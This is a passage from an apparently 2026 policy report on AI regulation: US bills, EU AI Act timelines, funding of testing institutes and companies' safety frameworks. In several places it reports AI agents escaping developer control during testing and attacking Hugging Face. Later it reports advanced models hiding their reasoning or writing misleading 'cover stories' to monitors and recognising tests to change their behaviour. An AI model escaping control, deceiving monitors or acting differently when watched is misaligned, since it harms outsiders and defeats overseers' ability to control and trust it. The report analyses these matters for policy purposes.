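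If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors more than a year before Illinois starts requiring them in 2028. But the Illinois law also regulates what auditors may see and what companies must publish, while the accord, as Stan notes, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies can also choose the standard the auditors judge them by, because no government has set one.

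If a company wrote the promises into its published safety framework, they would become enforceable in California, so a cautious company has a reason to leave them out.

### What the bills in Congress would do

The draft laws became stronger over the year. The Great American AI Act, the draft that would let federal officials license auditors, came before Coxon's warning. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from early June, probably this one, that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the FRONTIER Act was before the House as H.R. 9925 by late July. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the original version.

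The most demanding bills came later. Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's list of forbidden traits is broad enough to cover existing systems. On 19 November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced what became the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the SAFE AI Act's text with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act.

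| Bill | What triggers it | Main powers | State laws | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | A frontier developer's safety framework and audits | Federal officials license auditors and set minimum standards for frameworks | Probably overrides some of them temporarily | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation of an advanced model by an independent body | New regulator can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger ones in force | Revised by Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined |
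| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | New regulator must approve the release, with testing by independent bodies | Leaves stronger ones in force | Introduced by Schiff; no Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act | Planned use of a model, inside the company or outside | Government evaluators work inside companies; officials can block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger ones in force | Discussion draft; one Republican backer |
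| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | Outlaws such systems, pauses advanced AI development and creates a Department of AI | — | Introduced by Sanders and Casar |

None of these had become law by 4 December.

The stage at which each bill applies matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested. The MONITOR Act, which would only require approval before release, might not have covered them. The SAFE AI Act would have on-site evaluators test a model before the company used it internally. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect outsiders, which fits the Hugging Face attack well.

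The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill in Congress, apart from an outright ban, to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gained capabilities, or how many resources the company put into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A legislator worried only about hackers would have little reason to write these provisions. They suggest that at least three members of Congress, one of them a Republican, take loss of control seriously enough to propose costly limits.

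The bills drafted after the extinction warnings were stronger than those drafted before them, which is the best evidence from 2026 for the precondition view. The bills also became tougher despite September's voluntary accord, which gives no support to ControlAI's fear that half-measures relieve the pressure for real ones. But members of Congress had other reasons to be bolder by December. Voters had just shown that they disliked the AI industry, and more companies had admitted that their models had hacked outsiders. Introducing a bill is also an easy way to respond to alarm, since its sponsors give nothing up unless it passes.

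Republican support shrank as the demands on companies grew. The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican leader, but the revised one does not yet. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost at once. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, CAISI would not gain its power to limit the growth of capabilities until the summer of 2028.

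### Whether people must see a disaster first

A limited accident that alerts people to a larger danger is often called a warning shot. Some people who worry about extinction expect governments to do little until one happens, while others fear that the first disaster will come too late or that people will draw the wrong lesson from it.

Governments have passed some safety laws only after a disaster and others in response to scientific warnings. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Congress passed a version of it in 1938, and since then drug companies have had to show that new medicines are safe before selling them. Governments acted to save the ozone layer without waiting for deaths. Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans could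 destroy it, and the United States banned most of those sprays in 1978 based on the theory. Countries agreed on binding cuts in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, though there had still been no catastrophe. Manufacturers could find substitutes for the gases, which made the cuts much cheaper than a ban on superintelligence would be.

Mythos was more like the ozone hole than the poisoned medicine. Anyone with access could watch the model find a flaw and exploit it, so officials did not need to see an attack shut down a hospital first. The events of June therefore count against the idea that governments never act before a disaster. They suggest that a convincing demonstration can be enough, at least for a short and limited restriction.

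Nobody can demonstrate extinction in the same way, but the Hugging Face attack demonstrated part of that scenario, an escape from the developer's control. If the argument from demonstrations were right, the attack should have led to controls as firm as those on Fable 5. But seeing part of the danger was evidently not enough to bring such controls, and the federal government's most visible response was the accord's promise that companies would try to prevent similar break-ins.

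One explanation is that officials did not believe the larger story and took the July attack for another hacking incident. Another is that in June they already had a suitable law. Lutnick only had to sign a letter under a 2018 statute, but no existing law plainly lets a secretary stop a company from training or testing a model because it might escape. Just Security similarly wrote in June that without broader safety rules, the department might be able to use only private orders to individual companies. Bullock argues for building institutions early because of the same problem.

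Both explanations are probably partly right, and the events of 2026 cannot show which matters more. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary clear authority to halt a model that had escaped its developer's control. If the secretary did not use that authority after another attack like the one in July, disbelief would be the more likely explanation.

Samin predicted that governments would learn from accidents to keep AI away from criminals while investing in it themselves. This prediction fits the events of June very well. The executive order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, and it also makes it national policy to "cultivate America’s advanced AI-enabled capabilities". The export controls kept Fable 5 from foreigners because it was powerful. Neither measure aimed to limit the power of AI itself. The prediction fits December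 less well, since the SAFE AI Act would limit that power.

Congress passed the drug law within months of the deaths, apparently partly because a bill already existed. In September 2026, members who wanted to respond to Coxon were still arguing about what kind of law to pass, and the companies had their voluntary terms ready first. Congress now has detailed texts it could take up after the next alarm. Supporters of stronger rules may find these the most useful result of the September panic, although they will be of little use if the next incident is too large to recover from.

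Even then, alarm in Congress might not be enough. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The 42 senators and 120 representatives in Amram's count fall far short. Some members outside the count would vote for a bill because they worry about hacking, jobs or data centres. But unless Trump changes his mind, or decides that the accord should become law after all, the bill's supporters will need many votes from members whom the events of 2026 did not persuade.

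## How far law lags behind deployment, and where the time goes

Lawmaking has five stages. Officials notice a problem, somebody drafts a text, a legislature passes it, its duties start to apply, and officials gain the power to punish violations. People who call lawmaking slow usually mean the third stage, the time legislators take to agree. The delay at each stage has its own causes, and legislators who understood AI better could remove only some of them.

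### Three laws, stage by stage

The table gives dates for the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act in Congress. The numbers in brackets show how many leading models OpenAI released since the previous stage, excluding smaller versions.

| Law | Officials noticed | First full text | Passed | Duties began | Officials could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
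| EU AI Act | February 2020 | April 2021 (1) | June 2024 (4) | August 2025 (4) | August 2026 (7) |
| SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2025 (2) | September 2025 (4) | January 2026 (2) | January 2026 (0) |
| FRONTIER Act | May 2023 | June 2026 (12) | Not passed | – | – |

Choosing the dates in the first column involved some judgement. For the EU, it is the date of the European Commission's policy paper on AI. For California, it is the introduction of SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53. For Congress, it is a Senate hearing at which Sam Altman asked for licences for powerful models. The text of the FRONTIER Act first appeared in the draft Great American AI Act and became a separate bill in July 2026 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

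The European Commission took 14 months to turn its policy paper into a bill, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in that time. The European Parliament and national governments took another 38 months to agree on the law and adopt it, while OpenAI released GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Developers then had 14 months to prepare, during which OpenAI released o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. GPT-5 came out five days after the duties began. The Commission had to wait another year before it could fine anyone for breaching those duties, and by then OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6. OpenAI released 16 models over the whole process, which lasted about six and a half years. A third of that time (26 of 78 months) came after the law had passed.

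California took 23 months, during which eight models were released. Its job was easier because it had a single legislature and a mild bill that created no new regulator. Congress took three years to go from the hearing to the first text of the FRONTIER Act, although its members wrote many other AI bills in the meantime.

These counts are rough because they cover only one company and a model's name is partly marketing. GPT-5.1, for example, was a much smaller step than GPT-4. The EU's total also depends on the starting point, and falls to 44 months if measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Even so, new models came out every few months during the years the law took.

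### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit decisions and policing. Chatbot providers only had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. The scheme had no obvious place for a model that can write a poem, screen job applicants and help with a cyberattack, because the developer does not decide what people use it for.

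EU governments began drafting articles on general-purpose AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed on a text that left the Commission to write the duties later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties in the law itself. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. Under the deal negotiators reached in December, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for severe dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes a systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

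The EU took about a year after ChatGPT to agree on rules for the models behind it, but another 32 months to make those rules enforceable. Part of that time was needed for independent experts to write a code of practice explaining what the duties meant. They finished it in July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties began. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

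The high-risk rules, which were the main point of the original proposal, have been slower still. The Act set August 2026 as the date when most of them would apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, largely because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would follow. On that timetable, the rules for hiring tools would take effect more than six years after they were first proposed.

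Existential risk played almost no part in the Act's 2021 proposal, which was about health, safety and fundamental rights. Concern about extinction arrived while the bill was under negotiation. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in her annual speech to the Parliament in September 2023, three months before the deal. The final Act doesn't mention human extinction, but its preamble mentions "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The code of practice includes loss of control among four risks that developers must assess.

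So European legislators made rules relevant to extinction risk by adding them to a bill they had begun for other reasons. This counts against the strict precondition view, as the American state laws do. But the warnings of 2023 may have helped the binding duties survive objections from France, Germany and Italy, though nobody can tell how much.

The EU is now testing its powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) refers to attacks by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic on outside organisations during tests in the summer. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, and could end in fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that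 it was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the attacks at all. It exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents got out. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act doesn't cover the attacks, the EU will have to amend it, and an amendment goes through the same stages again.

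### Why bills wait in Congress

An American bill normally needs approval from a committee and then from the full House or Senate, in a vote that party leaders agree to schedule. The other chamber then has to repeat the process and pass the same text. Congress has few days to do all this. When Jacob Coxon's warning alarmed Congress in September 2026, the House had four working days left before the election, followed by a six-week recess, as Solender reported. Any unfinished bill lapses when a Congress ends. The FRONTIER Act and its rivals will lapse at the start of January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

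Several congressional committees handle AI, including those on commerce, science, defence and justice. Leaders can send one bill to several of them, and each can delay it. Control over a subject brings a committee's chair hearings, publicity and attention from lobbyists, so few chairs willingly give it up. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relays a New York Times report that disputes over jurisdiction were slowing legislation in November, even though members of both parties wanted it.

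Congress could get around its existing committees by creating a special one. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a Senate select committee that could demand executives' messages and financial records. Ted Lieu privately suggested a House version to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, who had not decided by mid-September. Some members disliked the plan because it might clash with existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it was popular and had a decent chance. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues for a third version with members from both chambers.

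Most select committees can investigate and recommend but can't send a bill to a vote. Such a committee would educate its members and then hand its conclusions to the same rival chairs. A committee that could write bills would save more time, but the chairs would have more reason to oppose it.

Members also have little technical help. A member of the House may employ at most 18 permanent staff to cover every policy subject and handle constituents' problems. Congress closed its own scientific advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and few members can fill the gap themselves. Among the exceptions, Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, Lieu studied computer science, and Don Beyer enrolled in a machine learning course in his seventies. All three have sponsored major AI bills, though none has yet got one passed, so technical training may well help a member to start a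 bill but hasn't so far been enough to pass one.

### What happens after a law passes

Legislators often leave the details to an agency, which has to publish a draft, consider public comments and explain its final choice. Companies can sue if it skips a step, so officials are careful. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, gives the example of a 2022 act that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had not settled which incidents count. Frontier AI laws use similar terms, such as "critical safety incident", and would invite the same arguments about what counts.

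Late start dates add to the lag. The RAISE Act, which CSIS says New York's legislature passed in June 2025, will take effect about a year and a half after that vote. Companies need time to write procedures and hire people, and New York has to set up its new office. A distant start date can also win over reluctant legislators, because opponents can hope to weaken the law before it applies. The EU's experience with its high-risk rules suggests this hope is reasonable.

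Khan sees a danger in the order in which parts of a federal law would take effect. OpenAI's proposal would override state laws and have CAISI work out how to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The override could take effect immediately, but the measurements could take years. Until they were ready, companies would be free of the state rules without yet facing working federal ones. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests were ready, but the companies want a single set of rules so that they don't have to follow several at once.

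### Who can test the models

The shortage of people and money is most obvious in testing. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, yet Britain spends far more on examining their models.

| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Probably about 30 | Roughly 100 |
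| Can it block a model? | No | No |
| Does it publish results? | Stopped in June 2026 | Yes, though it keeps many private |

The sources disagree about how much more money the British institute has than CAISI, mainly because they count CAISI's money differently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a loan, which raises CAISI's total to $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives £360 million of government backing, which presumably covers several years. In October the British government promised another £120 million,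 according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in May 2026 that CAISI needed at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A minimal version of that work would cost $26 million. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the coming fiscal year, but made that request before Mythos appeared.

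A House committee voted unanimously in June to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stopped the committee from going above $20 million, even though the committee's chairman and the bill's sponsor both wanted more.

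CAISI has had trouble with leadership as well as money. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned after about three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November the agency had been renamed CAISSI but still had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this arrangement will let politics affect its findings, while others hope it will bring the agency more influence and money.

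CAISI needs more influence. Its staff include some of the best technical people in Washington, but nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government's export controls took the model offline in June. Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders.

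The British institute has shown that good testers can work quickly. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and a team there broke the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had been able to examine both Mythos and Fable before their release. But the institute has no power to regulate, and it depends on the companies for access. It pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions.

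### What companies keep to themselves

Measuring the lag from public release makes it look shorter than it is, because a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during such a period of internal use. The British institute gets no information about how developers train the leading models. IFP says competition leads companies to keep secret much of what they know about their models' abilities, and that the few briefings policymakers receive tend to be general and sanitised. Officials therefore start the first stage, noticing, well after the companies do.

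Before Mythos, for example, people had warned for more than a year that models were getting close to its level of hacking ability, according to IFP. The government still had to set up a task force in a hurry, and weeks after the announcement the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure had no access to the model. The agency needed that access, or someone inside the company with a duty to tell it what was coming. More general briefings about risk would not have solved this problem.

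### Which delays better understanding would shorten

Conviction about the risk would help most before a law passes. A committee chair who thought AI might kill everyone would presumably care less about protecting the committee's jurisdiction, and party leaders could cancel a recess. Congress can act very quickly when it is frightened. In March 2020 it passed a pandemic relief package worth about $2 trillion roughly a week after senators published the first version. But that law mostly gave money away, which is easier than restricting a powerful industry.

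If Congress were convinced of the risk, it could also fix CAISI's budget in a single vote. Recruitment would be harder to fix, because even if the government offered more money, it would still be competing with companies that can pay a researcher millions. Researchers would still have to invent a reliable test for loss of control.

After a law passes, officials' understanding of the risk has less effect on how long regulation takes. Public consultation takes time however worried officials are, and companies need some notice of what they have to do. But legislators choose part of this delay. The EU's bans on practices such as social scoring applied six months after the AI Act came into force, while the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models applied only after two years. A more alarmed Parliament might have asked for that power sooner.

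Technically competent officials could save time by drafting definitions that didn't need years of argument, and testers with their own access to models would notice dangers earlier. Congress might have moved faster during much of the 37 months before the FRONTIER Act's first text if it had been convinced in 2023. But the 26 months after the AI Act's adoption would have been harder to shorten without people who knew how to write the standards and run the tests.

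### Ways to shorten the delay, and what they cost

A standing agency of experts, which Bullock wants Congress to build in advance, would save the most time because it could follow the models continuously. It would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI. The bigger problem is the risk of capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Khan points out that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable people it deals with, and in AI those people work for the companies. CAISI's year also shows how easily a president can replace an agency's director and suppress its reports.

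Legislators can let an agency write and revise the detailed rules, so that a new kind of model doesn't require a new law. The AI Act does this by allowing the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold. This would save less time in the United States, because agencies have to consult the public on each change. Also, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore have to spell out exactly what it was delegating, and members who don't trust the administration may not want to delegate.

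A third approach is to write the law once and apply it to models according to their measured capabilities. The law might require extra safeguards for any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. This rule would still cover the right models if training became ten times cheaper, whereas a threshold based on computing or cost goes out of date. The June executive order already works this way, since officials test how well models can hack to decide which ones it covers.

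Such a rule depends on a reliable test, though. Khan notes that even hacking and weapons-related abilities lack agreed methods of evaluation, and that there is no accepted measure for loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The British institute is studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, which could let a dangerous model avoid triggering the rule. Somebody also has to run the tests in time. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline.

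That could easily happen, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, which makes 30 a year, and a team of ten needs six weeks to examine one. Each team could examine eight or nine models a year, so the agency would need four teams, or 40 people. That is more than CAISI's whole staff, and they would have little time left to develop new tests.

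Licensed private auditors could add capacity without the government having to hire them all. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license and oversee them, although developers would not have to follow their recommendations. As in Illinois, though, the auditors would depend for business on the companies they examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* notes that safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would address the conflict of interest, but Congress would first have to create another institution. Khan suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testers could be quicker and more independent than a new private industry. This seems right for now, though private auditors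 would become more useful if dozens of companies reached the frontier.

### The case for slow lawmaking

Delay also gives people time to find mistakes. If the EU had passed the Commission's proposal within a few months in 2021, its AI law would not have covered general-purpose models, and lawmakers might have been reluctant to reopen it so soon. SB 1047's cost threshold would also have gone out of date within months. Public consultation lets small companies and citizens object to a rule that the largest companies helped write.

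Laws passed in haste also have a poor record. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, with little debate, and gave the government broad surveillance powers. In 2015, after a public scandal, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records that officials had carried out under one of those powers. A law passed in the week after an AI disaster could be just as broad and take just as long to correct.

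This is a good argument for delay only when somebody uses the time to find out what the rule should be, as in consultation and debate. Much of the delay in 2026 was not spent that way. Nobody was improving the FRONTIER Act while committee chairs argued about who should handle it, or during the House's recess. The EU used its three years of negotiation to add rules for general-purpose models, but companies still could not follow its high-risk duties because the standards weren't ready.

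Legislators who have to act quickly can limit the harm from mistakes by giving a law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they vote to keep it. This would suit AI, where any threshold or definition is likely to be wrong within a few years. But many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers had expiry dates too, and in 2006 Congress made most of them permanent.

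## Can companies' own restraint fill the gap?

An AI company can stop a training run the day it decides to, while the EU took six and a half years to get from a policy paper to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. Companies also know more about their models than any government does. If they held back whenever their models became dangerous, slow lawmaking would matter much less. Several have published the conditions under which they would hold back, and those conditions came under pressure in 2025 and 2026.

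### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published account of how it tests for and handles severe risks from its models. The details differ, but the usual procedure has four steps:

1. The company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, and at what level. It might choose the point at which a model gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. This level is called a capability threshold.
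2. Staff test each new model to see whether it has reached the threshold.
3. If it has, the company must add certain safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer or better protection against theft.
4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model, or whether to withhold it.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes one kind of test in which beginners simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose 10 out of 100 succeed without the model and 30 out of 100 succeed with it. The model has tripled their success rate, and the company then has to judge whether this crosses its threshold.

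The company makes every decision in this procedure, including how to word the threshold. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can still rewrite the framework.

### Which frameworks changed, and why

Before OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The first change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The second means that a single competitor's release could lead OpenAI to loosen its own limit.

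Other parts of the revision were stricter. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported new categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. Both are closer to loss of control than anything OpenAI removed. But OpenAI stopped testing how persuasive its models were, even though recent ones had already reached medium risk.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier policy had required particular safeguards at each level of capability and a pause if Anthropic could not provide them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argued that specific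 promises had been a mistake and that the company should set itself goals instead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of whether people can still trust the company.

Anthropic's reasoning is defensible. A company that stops alone may lose its place in the market without making anyone much safer, as in the earlier example of two companies racing. But the reasoning counts against the hope that voluntary restraint can make up for missing laws, because Anthropic gave the missing laws as a reason to promise less.

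California's fines may also have encouraged Anthropic to promise less, although the company did not cite them as a reason and had supported the law. In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match its duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If regulators can enforce only the governance framework, those extra practices will remain voluntary.

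OpenAI tightened its rules in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. Detectors now inspect the internal activity of its stronger models during training and tests that involve tools, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

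These are expensive precautions that no law required. However, OpenAI only began monitoring all training in which models used tools after the attack. It also released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding that Astra might be critically dangerous. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had made enough progress on safety "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

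### What the Mythos delay achieved

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a better argument for voluntary restraint, because the company held the model back before anyone had used it to do harm. On 7 April 2026 it gave a preview version only to a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

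The programme was meant to give defenders a head start by letting partners use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers with similar models found them. By the time of the announcement, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not expect the advantage to last, and warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

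The delay lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, as Epoch AI estimated, nine weeks was a little under a third of that lead. The benefit is hard to measure because Project Glasswing depended on finding flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure of the model's advantage there. A flaw also remains dangerous until people install the fix, and hospitals and small businesses are often slow to do so. But the delay gave governments time to react, and President Trump signed the executive order on testing a week before Fable 5 came out.

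Anthropic decided on its own to end the delay, and its reasoning seems to have changed. In April it had argued that the software industry needed time to prepare, but in June it relied on safeguards to keep the dangerous abilities away from ordinary users. Nobody outside the company had to agree that the industry was ready or that the safeguards worked. Within three days, a disputed report that researchers could bypass the safeguards had led the government to impose export controls.

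Anthropic also chose who got time to prepare. A government might have started with the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure, which still had no access weeks after Anthropic's partners did. But because no law required a warning, the alternative in April was probably a public release that gave no one time to prepare.

### Why an unreleased model can still be dangerous

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies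 to stop training new models.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. But the account fits what the companies have admitted about their own incidents, and it identifies a weakness in their safeguards. Monitors often look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". OpenAI's new monitoring uses written reasoning where available, but it also examines the model's actions and internal activity.

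Staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Keeping a model internal would prevent a customer from using it to plan an attack. It would do much less about loss of control, because the model would still run on the company's computers, often with tools and access to the company's code. An unreleased model attacked Hugging Face. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, so companies evidently use these models for their most ambitious work. If that work includes designing the next model, a company could withhold every release and still move quickly towards recursive self-improvement.

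Keeping models internal also has political drawbacks. A few companies would have abilities nobody else had, and outsiders would see less of what AI could do. Legislators would then be debating systems even further ahead of any they could try themselves. Some people want the companies to sell specific products based on the models without giving customers the models. That would keep money coming in, but the dangers of internal use would remain.

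Anthropic largely agreed with this criticism. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The company had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This reply is mainly about release, although OpenAI's August measures also cover training and internal tests. Neither reply gives outsiders a way to find out how dangerous the internal models are.

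### Limits based on perplexity

In late November OpenAI proposed that companies agree in advance on a level of capability that each would promise not to exceed until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

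A limit needs a measurement, and OpenAI suggested perplexity. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen, and a lower number is better. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

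Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a collection of OpenAI's private code. Assuming natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity tracks the underlying progress, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Unlike the computing thresholds in existing laws, perplexity would not go out of date as training became more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the testing organisation METR who preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason but was not sure it was the right measure.

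Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details in Chinese.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

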